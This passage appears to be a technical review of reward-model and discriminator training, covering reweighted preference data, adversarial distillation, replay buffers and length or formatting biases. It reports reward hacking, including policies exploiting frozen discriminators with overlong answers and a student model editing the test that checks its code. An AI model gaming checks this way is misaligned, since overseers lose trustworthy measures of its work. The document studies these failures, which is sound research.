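Suppose that, out of 100 comparisons, one has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 99.5 and their squares to about 2,525, so the effective sample size is $n_{\text{eff}} = 99.5^2 / 2{,}525 \approx 3.9$. The loss estimate is then about as noisy as one from 4 equally weighted comparisons. Reweighting a large dataset can therefore cause the same problem as training on a small fresh pool.

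Even modest changes in the policy greatly reduce the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$. The average squared weight under the old policy equals the average weight under the new one, which is at least $e^{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the policies and the 2 comes from the two responses in each pair. For a large dataset of $N$ comparisons, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is therefore at most about $N e^{-2D}$. For the 278,496 pairs in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments, this limit would be about 38,000 at a divergence of 1 nat and about 13 at 5 nats.

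Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights only in their toy task. For language models, they capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. The highest possible weight is then 1.002, and a pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write still gets a weight of 0.986. This keeps the effective sample size almost equal to the full number of comparisons, but the weighting barely changes the data the reward model trains on.

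The method nevertheless did better than ordinary RLHF in every reported setting. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of summaries that beat the reference rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on chatbot instructions were smaller, a little over three points for each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the gold reward model as both labeler and judge, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. All these figures come from single runs.

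It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. In one set of runs, Ackermann and colleagues left out the limit on the ratios and varied the power from 0.001 to 0.03. At 0.03, the weight of the pair that had become a million times less likely falls substantially, to 0.66. The share of winning summaries was 74.3% at the lowest power and 72.2% at the highest, with no steady trend in between. Ordinary training reached 64.4%. In the separate run where moving only the reference point of the KL penalty gave most of the gain, the full method with two reward models added only one percentage point.

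Settling this would require a test against a reward model refitted on the old comparisons with equal weights, which Ackermann and colleagues did not run. Such a refit might help by itself. The split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues showed that part of what a policy gains against one reward model is specific to that model, and a refitted model may not share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. However, replacing the reward model after every 100,000 training samples worked better than replacing it more often. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the value network, a part of the reinforcement learning algorithm that predicts the reward, has to start again each time the reward model changes.

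### Reward models that work for only one policy

Earlier evidence about reward models trained alongside a changing policy comes from simulated control tasks. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested such reward models by freezing them and using them to train a new policy from random starting weights. If a reward model has learned what good behavior is, the new policy should learn it too.

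McKinney and colleagues' main task was HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run. The true reward increases with the robot's forward speed and decreases with the forces it uses. A program used this reward to compare short clips of the robot's behavior, providing 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The reward model trained on the accumulated comparisons, and the policy trained on the rewards it produced. They then varied how long the policy trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five new policies.

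Longer training improved the original policy, but new policies trained from scratch with the resulting reward model did worse. In the long runs, nearly all the clips showed a robot that already ran well, while the short runs produced clips at every level of skill. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and could not guide a policy that had yet to learn it. They did not test this by adding clips of poor running to the long runs. The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where extra training left the new policies about as good as before.

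This failure differs from sample memorization. A reward model could rank new clips from the original policy perfectly and still give misleading rewards to a policy that has just started training, so testing it on held-out clips from the original policy would not reveal the problem. Retraining a policy from scratch does reveal it, but this requires another full training run.

In a second grid world, a wall with a narrow gap divided the grid in half, and the true reward favored staying in one half. The original policy rarely visited the other half, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and single reward networks sometimes gave very high scores to places there. Some new policies pursued those high scores and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks trained on resampled data, every new policy did at least as well as the original.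 The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so their performance did not indicate that new policies could fail.

Some learned rewards avoid this failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct an existing reward function. The corrected rewards still trained new policies to near-optimal behavior in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. In glucose monitoring, however, the new policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the policy used during the repair. A learned reward may therefore remain useful only until a new policy has optimized it about as much as earlier policies did.

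The main runs by Wolf and colleagues included a mild version of this test in language models. They restarted the policy each round, and in the latest-only runs it trained against a reward model that had seen only responses from a much more optimized policy. The restarted policy still did better than in the first round and showed no sign of the HalfCheetah failure. However, it had an easier start, because a fine-tuned language model already writes sensible responses, while a robot with random weights begins with behavior that the comparisons hardly cover.

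## What happens when a reward model is updated at every step as a discriminator?

A reward model updated after every batch of the policy's outputs is much harder for the policy to exploit than a frozen one. But each update uses very few outputs from the latest policy, and several groups now mix in older ones. Mixing improved results in the two language-model experiments that tested it directly, but neither established whether the older outputs helped by reducing overfitting to the latest batch or by stopping the reward model from forgetting earlier failures.

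### Generative adversarial distillation

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Companies often sell access to a model's text but not its probabilities, so the student can learn only from the teacher's written answers. The usual method is to fine-tune the student on those answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which rewards the student for its own answers. The student is the policy, and a discriminator is its reward model.

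The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. GAD pairs the teacher's answer with one the student has just written and trains the discriminator on the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the teacher's answer as the winner.

The student learns from these scores through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the student generates several answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely.

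Ye and colleagues used about 200,000 chat prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. During a warm-up epoch, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learned to tell the two models apart. They then ran two epochs of GAD in batches of 256. GPT-4o graded the students' answers against reference answers, on a scale where 50 means parity. A 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 48.7 to 50.8 on held-out prompts, compared with 49.2 for fine-tuning alone and 51.7 for the teacher.

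A single batch is a very small fresh pool, but GAD's discriminator has little chance to memorize samples because it trains on each student answer only once. It sees each teacher answer once per epoch, three times in all, while the GAN experiments repeated their smallest face subset thousands of times. The discriminator also keeps its weights from batch to batch, whereas Wolf and colleagues restarted their reward models every round. Its early training matters a good deal, since without the warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell to 49.0, and its average on three other prompt collections fell from 50.0 to 47.7, below the 48.3 that fine-tuning alone achieved.

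### Freezing the discriminator

To test whether updating the discriminator mattered, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one epoch, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used it to train the student. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps with GAD's continually updated discriminator.

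The frozen discriminator had trained on far more answers from one version of the student than GAD's discriminator ever gets from any version, so a shortage of samples can't explain its failure. It failed because it was stale, as BigGAN's discriminator did when Brock and colleagues froze it. The evidence that GAD is stable is limited, because the symptom Ye and colleagues describe is answer length, and they took their final scores from checkpoints selected for high grades and an acceptable length.

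In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used an updated discriminator to train a student to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a code file. The student could also cheat by editing the test that checked the code. Its reward was the test result multiplied by the discriminator's estimate that the output was a demonstration. Cheating rose around step 30 and soon fell back to nearly zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator could use it to recognize the student's outputs. The final cheating rate was 1%, compared with over 96% for students rewarded on the test result alone.

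### The ideal discriminator's score

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out which score minimizes GAD's loss. For a fixed prompt, let the teacher write answer $i$ with probability $\tau_i$ and let the student answers in the discriminator's training data include it with probability $q_i$. Take two answers $i$ and $j$ whose scores differ by $d = r_i - r_j$. The teacher writes $i$ and the student $j$ with probability $\tau_i q_j$, and the reverse happens with probability $\tau_j q_i$. Since $-\log\sigma(d) = \log(1+e^{-d})$, these two cases contribute

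$$\tau_i q_j \log(1+e^{-d}) + \tau_j q_i \log(1+e^{d})$$

to the average loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^d = \tau_i q_j / (\tau_j q_i)$, so

$$d = \log\frac{\tau_i}{q_i} - \log\frac{\tau_j}{q_j}.$$

A single scoring rule meets this condition for every pair of answers at once:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so GRPO removes it. The ideal GAN discriminator follows the same rule, since $\log\big(D/(1-D)\big)$ equals $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_G)$. The derivation assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any score, and a nonzero probability for every answer under both models.

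The formula shows why even a perfect discriminator becomes exploitable once frozen. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and the student 20%. The ideal score gap in favor of A is $\log(0.8/0.2) - \log(0.2/0.8) = \log 16 \approx 2.77$. If training moves the student to 95% A, an updated discriminator's gap becomes $\log(0.8/0.95) - \log(0.2/0.05) \approx -1.56$, which pushes the student back toward B. The frozen gap is still 2.77, so the student keeps moving toward A until it writes nothing else. Length can keep growing in the same way if the teacher's answers were longer than the student's when the discriminator was frozen, because the score keeps rewarding length even after the student's answers become longer than the teacher's.

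A strong KL penalty would prevent this overshoot. The policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. If the frozen discriminator was trained against answers from that same starting policy, $\beta = 1$ gives exactly the teacher's distribution. Ma and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the two values aren't strictly comparable, but a penalty that weak does little to stop the overshoot.

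Trained discriminators differ from the ideal one. In the puzzle experiment by Damani and colleagues, 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, so an ideal discriminator would have favored cheating whenever the student cheated less often than that. But the student ended up cheating 1% of the time. The formula also measures only resemblance to the teacher, which does not always mean quality.

### Mixing in older student answers

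Because $q$ appears in the ideal score, the target moves with every student update. Ma and colleagues slow it down by storing recent comparisons, each with its prompt, teacher answer and student answer, and drawing a share $\rho$ of every discriminator batch from this store. They call the stored student answers persistent negatives. If $h$ is the distribution of the stored answers and $\pi$ the current student, the discriminator trains on

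$$q = (1-\rho)\,\pi + \rho\, h.$$

The student still trains only on its newest answers.

In the two-answer example, suppose that earlier versions of the student wrote A half the time. With $\rho = 0.5$, the mixture contains 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls from 2.77 to $\log(0.8/0.35) - \log(0.2/0.65) \approx 2.01$. Ma and colleagues argue that the student's current 20% rate of writing A may be a temporary dip, in which case the gap of 2.77 is too large.

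Under GRPO, however, this change would have no effect. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so with only two distinct scores the student gets the same update from 2.77 as from 2.01. Older answers affect the update when they change the order of the scores or, with three or more distinct answers, their relative spacing. Ma and colleagues found both kinds of change in one pair of finished discriminators. When the two discriminators ranked the same eight answers to each of 128 held-out prompts, the average rank correlation was 0.80.

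Their main experiment trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the GPT-5-Chat answers released with GAD. GAD and the modified method started from the same warmed-up checkpoint and used the same number of discriminator comparisons and updates. GAD's batches of 256 contained only fresh comparisons, while the modified method drew half of each batch from a replay buffer of the 4,096 most recent comparisons. Three language models then graded the students' answers to four collections of prompts, again on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer.

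| Student | Judge | Before distillation | GAD | With older answers | Gain over GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

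The gains are small in absolute terms. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, moving from 50 to 51 on this scale means scoring about 8.3 instead of 8. But the gains are large compared with what GAD achieved in the same runs. For the Qwen student, the older answers added more than GAD itself did, according to two of the three judges.

The method beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt collection. Ma and colleagues point out that these results are far from independent, because the combinations share prompts, reference answers and grading instructions. They trained each student with three random seeds, which is too few to estimate the variation between runs precisely.

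They also measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer just before each update. In one run of 748 updates, older answers raised the average accuracy from 89.4% to 90.3% and cut the number of dips below 50% from six to one. The lowest value rose from 41.4% to 46.1%. Each discriminator scored answers from its own student, so the improvement may come from a steadier discriminator, a student that was easier to recognize, or both.

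The discriminator hadn't yet trained on these student answers, so its average accuracy of nearly 90% suggests that most of what it had learned carried over to the next batch. It might also have recognized teacher answers from earlier epochs, which would raise its accuracy even if it had learned nothing about the student. Ma and colleagues don't report its accuracy on each batch after training on that batch, which would show how much it had memorized.

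The buffer added no data. About 256 comparisons enter it at each step and stay for 16 steps. Each comparison has a 50% chance of being in the fresh part of its own batch, and the discriminator draws it from the buffer an average of 0.5 times. The discriminator therefore uses each comparison about once, as in GAD, but the buffer spreads that use over time, so one update can include answers from as many as 17 versions of the student.

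### A critic that forgets

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports a stronger effect in RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), its method for teaching reasoning from expert answers alone. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions. The critic compares each policy answer with an expert's, reasons about them in text, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's pairs come from the current batch and half from a replay buffer of all past policy answers.

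A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.3% of a collection of mathematics problems, compared with 35.4% when trained without the replay buffer. Cai and colleagues removed five components in turn, and removing the buffer caused the largest drop. It erased the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers, which reached 35.7%. The margin of error, about 1.9 points on each figure, accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

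Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to fluctuate sharply after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every pair a tie. It received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert, 0 for a wrong pick and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gave the highest expected reward when the critic's chance of picking correctly was below 55%. By the end, it was apparently doing little better than guessing. Constant ties give every policy answer the same reward, so the policy stops learning.

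Cai and colleagues attribute the swings to forgetting. In their account, the policy cycles through a fixed set of ways to fool the critic, and as the critic learns to resist the latest one, it loses its resistance to the others. They infer this from the swings, but testing the critic on stored answers from earlier in the run would have been more direct.

Forgetting may not explain all the instability. When RARO trained a model to write poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the buffer. Cai and colleagues compare this to the way GAN discriminators overfit to "transient artifacts", and cite Karras and colleagues' work on small image sets.

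The mathematics result rules out one reason for keeping old answers, which is that the critic's target ordering changes with the policy. If a problem has one correct answer and the expert always gives it, then $\tau$ is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other. An ideal critic would always rank the correct answer first, however often the policy made each mistake. The buffer must therefore have compensated for a weakness of the actual critic, which couldn't verify every answer. Using one model as both policy and critic could make that weakness worse, because each policy update also changes the critic.

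### Training with fewer old outputs, or none

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) gives the clearest example of a language-model discriminator working without a replay buffer. In its basic method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a separate judge model learns to estimate the probability that an answer came from a reference set, and this probability is the policy's only reward. The judge trains on the policy's current outputs, with none from earlier steps. On four-digit multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained the policy as well as an exact checker did. On a coding version of arithmetic puzzles, a 32-billion-parameter judge did better than the checker after 4,000 steps.

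Bou and colleagues restrain the judge differently, by skipping its updates when its recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number in a row. They added a buffer of randomly chosen past outputs to reduce forgetting only in their last experiment, on generating grant abstracts from titles. They also began averaging the judge's weights over time in that experiment, so its results don't isolate the effect of the buffer.

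RARO needed a buffer and RAL did not. The type of task can't explain this, because RAL's multiplication problems, like RARO's mathematics problems, have fixed correct answers. Any of three other differences could be responsible. RAL keeps the judge separate from the policy, while RARO uses one model as both policy and critic. RAL also trains its judge by ordinary classification, while RARO trains its critic by reinforcement learning. Finally, multiplication is much easier to check than RARO's problems.

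Evidence from robot control is less informative. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot policy to pick up an object and put it on a plate, using a discriminator that compared the student's joint positions with a fixed bank of 12,800 recorded from a teacher. They kept the latest four batches of student data "to reduce overfitting to one batch". When they introduced this buffer along with new inputs, a new reward formula and weight decay, success stayed at 26.2%, where it had started. A run with the same discriminator recipe but a higher policy learning rate reached 68.8%. They never ran a comparison that changed only the buffer.

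| System | Older outputs used | Stated purpose | Result without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | none | – | stable in the original runs |
| Ma and colleagues | half of each batch, from about 16 recent steps | a steadier target, less forgetting | 1.0–2.0 points lower |
| RARO | half of the critic's pairs, from the whole run | less forgetting | 35.4% instead of 41.3%, then collapse |
| RAL | random past outputs, last experiment only | less forgetting | matched an exact checker on multiplication |
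| TAD (robot control) | latest four batches | less overfitting to one batch | not tested separately |

None of these comparisons found older outputs harmful, though only two of them tested the question directly.

### Overfitting to the latest batch or forgetting earlier failures

Under the overfitting explanation, each update fits accidental features of the latest few hundred answers, which makes the scores of the next answers noisy. Mixing in other batches helps because these features seldom recur across batches. Under the forgetting explanation, the discriminator learns to penalize a failure, the student stops producing it, and later batches contain no examples of it. The penalty then fades as training changes the discriminator's weights, and the student can score well with the old failure again.

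Under the density-ratio formula, a penalty can fade even when the discriminator is perfect. Suppose the teacher refuses to answer a certain question 1% of the time and the student refuses 30% of the time. Ignoring the constant, the ideal score of a refusal is $\log(0.01/0.3) \approx -3.4$. If the student cuts its refusals to 0.1%, the score rises to $\log(0.01/0.001) \approx 2.3$, because the student now refuses less than the teacher. If half the batch comes from the earlier period, the score is $-2.7$ and refusals remain discouraged, so older outputs would help even if the network never overfitted or forgot anything.

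The results of Ma and colleagues don't fit either explanation neatly. Their method used half as many fresh answers per update as GAD. If the problem were too few samples from the current student, this should have made things worse, unless answers from the last 16 steps were nearly as good as fresh ones. But a buffer that covers only the previous 16 steps of a 748-step run can't preserve examples of failures the student stopped making long before, so it could at most damp short cycles. The variety of prompts may also have mattered. GRPO needs eight answers to each prompt, so fresh comparisons share prompts and teacher answers, and drawing from the buffer may have given each batch a wider selection of both.

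A better test would train one discriminator on batches of 512 fresh comparisons and another on batches of 256 fresh and 256 older ones, with the same number of distinct prompts in each batch. If the problem is overfitting to a small fresh sample, the 512 fresh comparisons should work at least as well as the mixture. The mixture should work better if the problem is forgetting, because fresh answers don't include failures that the student has stopped producing, however many are sampled. Another run with a buffer covering all of training would show how far back the useful outputs go.

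To observe the mechanism, researchers would also hold out some answers from every version of the student from training. Overfitting would show up as higher accuracy on the batch just used for training than on fresh held-out answers. If the discriminator were forgetting, its accuracy on an early version's held-out answers would start high and decline later. Mathematics problems would suit this test because the ideal ranking of answers stays fixed, so a change in that ranking could not explain a decline. Feeding both discriminators the same recorded sequence of student answers would separate the effects of changes in the student from those of changes in the discriminator. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues ran these comparisons.

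### The cost of an older pool

Training the discriminator on older answers biases its scores for the current student. Suppose the teacher writes A 80% of the time, the older answers contain 60% A, and the student has already overshot to 90%. If an ideal discriminator is trained only on fresh answers, A's score minus the other answer's score is $\log(0.8/0.9) - \log(0.2/0.1) \approx -0.81$, which corrects the overshoot. An equal mixture of older and fresh answers contains 75% A, so the gap becomes $\log(0.8/0.75) - \log(0.2/0.25) \approx 0.29$, and the student moves even further toward A. GRPO's rescaling doesn't help, because it changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

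With half the batch from the buffer, the student's incentive to change disappears only when the mixture matches the teacher, which means

$$\pi = 2\tau - h.$$

The student overshoots the teacher by as much as the stored answers fall short. If the teacher answers A 80% of the time and the stored answers contain 78% A, the student settles at 82%. If they contain only 60% A, the student rises to 100%. A buffer of 16 steps soon replaces its contents, so the error should shrink as the student settles. RARO's buffer keeps answers from the whole run, so it preserves more failures but lags further behind the current policy.

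Ma and colleagues state that older answers reduce the mean squared error of the score if the squared bias they introduce is smaller than the variance they remove. In the first two-answer example, the gap fell from 2.77 to 2.01, a bias of 0.77, or 0.59 when squared. If estimates from fresh answers alone had a variance of 1, estimates from the mixture would need a variance below 0.41 to have a lower error. Ma and colleagues assume that the variance falls enough, but they measure neither the bias nor the variance. A mixed batch is no larger than a fresh one, so mixing doesn't automatically reduce the variance.

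Older comparisons did no visible harm in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, where the policy restarted each round. But a GAD student never restarts, so as its answers become less like those in the buffer, the buffered answers become less useful for training the discriminator to score its current ones.

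## Do the memorized distinctions track quality or surface features?

A reward model that fits a very small pool has probably learned incidental features, because there are far more of them than real signs of quality. A larger pool rules out features that fit by chance, but not those that regularly go with the label, such as a teacher's formatting habits or the extra length that annotators prefer. Evidence for this comes from a calculation, experiments with simulated robots, and tests of finished language-model reward models.

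### Two tests and four cases

If a reward model has learned to give higher scores to responses with a certain property, we can test whether that property still separates outputs labeled better from those labeled worse in held-out fresh samples. We can also test whether human judges prefer responses with the property, or whether a gold reward scores them higher. A property can pass either test and fail the other, so there are four cases.

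| | Agrees with quality | Does not agree with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on held-out fresh samples | preferring correct arithmetic | preferring the teacher's bold headings |
| Fails on held-out fresh samples | penalizing one false date from a single losing response | preferring a phrase from a single winning story |

A reward model that penalizes the false date is right to do so, but it has not learned to check dates, so it does no better on new responses. The memorized phrase neither indicates quality nor helps on new responses, and testing on held-out samples reveals this. The headings are a surface feature, a property that can separate the training samples without making an output better. Like "Certainly" in the earlier example, they pass the test on held-out samples.

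*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It assumes that a real quality attribute keeps the same relation to the reward when writing and labeling are repeated with a different writer or labeler, while a spurious attribute's relation may change. Testing on held-out fresh samples repeats only the sampling, with the same policy, teacher and annotators. Replacing the teacher could show that the headings are a quirk, but not if the new teacher also uses them.

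### Why small pools favor incidental features

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to quality, such as whether the third sentence starts with a vowel. In every comparison, exactly one of the two responses has a given feature, and a fair coin decides whether that response wins. A feature separates 10 comparisons perfectly if it is always in the winner or always in the loser, which has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^{10} = 1/512$. About 20 of the 10,000 features are therefore expected to do this by chance. With 20 comparisons, the expected number falls to about 0.02.

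If one additional feature does track quality and agrees with the label 75% of the time, it separates 10 comparisons perfectly with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. A reward model that selected only features with perfect separation would pick up about 20 useless ones and usually miss the one that tracks quality.

As the pool grows, irrelevant features soon stop fitting it perfectly, but some can still fit it as well as the quality feature does. The last column of the table counts the irrelevant features that reach at least 75% accuracy in either direction.

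| Comparisons | Irrelevant features that fit perfectly | Chance that the quality feature fits perfectly | Irrelevant features at least 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 6% | 1,100 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 410 |
| 40 | practically 0 | 0.001% | 22 |
| 60 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1.3 |
| 80 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.09 |

With 20 comparisons, about 400 irrelevant features look as predictive as the quality feature, but with 80 the quality feature usually stands out. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of features. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance of extreme averages, at most $2F e^{-N/8}$ of $F$ irrelevant features are expected to reach 75% accuracy on $N$ comparisons. This bound drops below one at about 80 comparisons for 10,000 features and at about 150 for 100 million.

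These numbers are idealized. Real features are not independent (long answers contain more lists, for example), so there are fewer separate chances for a coincidence. But the calculation covers only one feature at a time, while a network can add up hundreds of weak ones. By Cover's formula, 512 features together can often fit 1,000 comparisons with random labels, so a pool large enough to rule out single features may still be too small to rule out combinations.

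The calculation also assumes that the reward model has no prior knowledge, and this is its most questionable assumption. A pretrained language model treats some features as more likely than others, because it has learned a great deal about correct and relevant answers and little to make it connect opening vowels with quality.

Suppose exactly one feature predicts the label with 75% accuracy and the reward model must learn which one. By Bayes' rule, if the quality feature gets 15 of 20 comparisons right, it must start out about 1,500 times as plausible as each irrelevant feature to end up with even odds against all of them together. If it gets 30 of 40 right, a ratio of about 100 is enough. Pretraining may well favor quality over vowels by that much. But it also teaches a model to represent length, formatting and style, so it may favor these features too. A small pool would then lead a pretrained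 reward model toward familiar surface features more often than toward arbitrary ones.

### Robot discriminators that learned irrelevant cues

The clearest experiments come from earlier work on robots and control. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method, trains a discriminator to tell a robot's behavior from an expert's and rewards the robot when the discriminator classifies its behavior as the expert's.

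*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations per task. On a task that required lifting a red block, an improved version of GAIL earned a reward of about 165 out of 200. This version ended an episode early once the robot seemed to be succeeding. Adding two more blocks that had no role in the task reduced the reward to about 30.

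The discriminator had memorized where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues confirmed this by testing it on 25 held-out demonstrations. It scored these below 0.5, as if the robot had produced them, but scored its training demonstrations close to 1. The same method did much better in another run, where they started the robot's training episodes from block layouts taken from the demonstrations so that the layout no longer identified the expert.

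They also changed the color of the gripper in the demonstrations, and performance dropped again, but for a different reason. The color identifies the expert in every frame of every demonstration, so held-out demonstrations would not expose the problem and additional ones would not fix it. Unlike block positions, gripper color still distinguishes the expert on held-out samples, but it does not indicate quality.

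Their remedy, TRAIL, deals with both cues. It collects the first 10 frames of expert and robot episodes, before any task behavior is visible. If the discriminator can tell these frames apart, it must be using something irrelevant. Let $G$ be the usual objective that the discriminator maximizes,

$$G(s_E, s_A) = \sum_i \log D(s_E^{(i)}) + \log\big(1 - D(s_A^{(i)})\big),$$

where $s_E$ are expert frames and $s_A$ are the robot's. With $\hat{s}$ for the early frames, TRAIL maximizes

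$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\, G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A).$$

The second term reverses the training signal on early frames whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of them correctly. Training therefore removes any cue visible in those frames, and nobody has to list the cues in advance.

| Method | Random image changes in discriminator training | Reward, one block | Reward, two extra blocks |
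|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | no | 115 | 5 |
| GAIL with early stopping | yes | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | no | 165 | 10 |
| TRAIL | yes | 155 | 180 |

With the extra blocks, neither the constraint nor the random image changes (cropping, rotation, noise and color shifts) worked alone, but together they solved the task. TRAIL's discriminator scored held-out demonstrations about the same as the ones it was trained on. Żołna and colleagues argue that general regularization cannot replace the constraint, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to reward lifting one. They used 100 demonstrations throughout, so the experiments do not show how many would have prevented the memorization.

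Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, treat the same weakness but use the word "spurious" more narrowly, for features that do not generalize beyond the training set. That covers block positions but not gripper color. Their method assumes that the training data comes from several settings, such as different experts or several versions of the policy in a replay buffer. A useful feature should predict the label equally well in each setting. They multiply the discriminator's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and add a penalty to its loss $\mathcal{L}$:

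$$\mathcal{L}(D) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(w \cdot D) \big|_{w=1} \right\|^2.$$

The penalty is zero only if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss. If a feature is reliable in one setting and unreliable in another, a discriminator that uses it will be underconfident in the first or overconfident in the second, so the penalty discourages using it.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann trained on 10 expert trajectories and tested two imitation methods with two reinforcement learning algorithms on four simulated walking or running robots. The penalty raised the average reward in all 16 combinations, but the variation often exceeded the gain. For a four-legged robot trained with GAIL, the average reward rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. On a simpler navigation task, they compared penalties of several strengths with no penalty. Their figures show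 an improvement in only 16 of 32 comparisons, although they describe the effect as consistent. They did not vary the number of demonstrations or test the discriminator on held-out ones, so the higher rewards are only indirect evidence that the discriminator stopped using spurious features.

### Length, formatting and authorship in language-model reward models

Recent work on language models has mostly tested finished reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*. To isolate the effect of length, they had a language model answer grade-school math problems and collected three answers to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. The oldest reward model, built on the pretrained text encoder DeBERTa, did no better than chance at choosing between the two unpadded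 answers. But it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so a test that used only padded answers would have made it seem able to check arithmetic.

Several newer reward models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such curation can overcorrect.

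Formatting has a similar effect. The RM-Bench benchmark varies the style of responses separately from their correctness. In its Easy setting the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard setting the wrong one does. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance in the Hard setting. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an ordinary reward model scored 87.6% on Easy but only 42.0% on Hard, so it usually chose the more elaborate response even when that response was wrong. In a single run, a correction aimed only at length lowered the Easy score to 46.3% and raised the Hard score to 72.0%. The correction seems to have replaced a preference for elaborate responses with a preference for plain ones.

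Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models respond to which language model wrote a text. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable a response was under that model compared with the others. A high value means the response resembles that model's writing. Across 4,800 responses, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. These larger correlations correspond to 4–16% of the variation in how the responses ranked. They do not prove that the reward models respond to authorship itself, since responses typical of a stronger language model may also be better.

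Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, that reward models ranked responses slightly higher when they came from the language-model family the reward model was built on. This is consistent with their reinforcement learning results, in which performance could fall significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different families.

A reward model can sometimes be made less sensitive to a surface feature with little loss of accuracy. Fein and colleagues averaged the network's internal activations for padded answers and for concise ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and subtracted the component along it from each response's activations. For the DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

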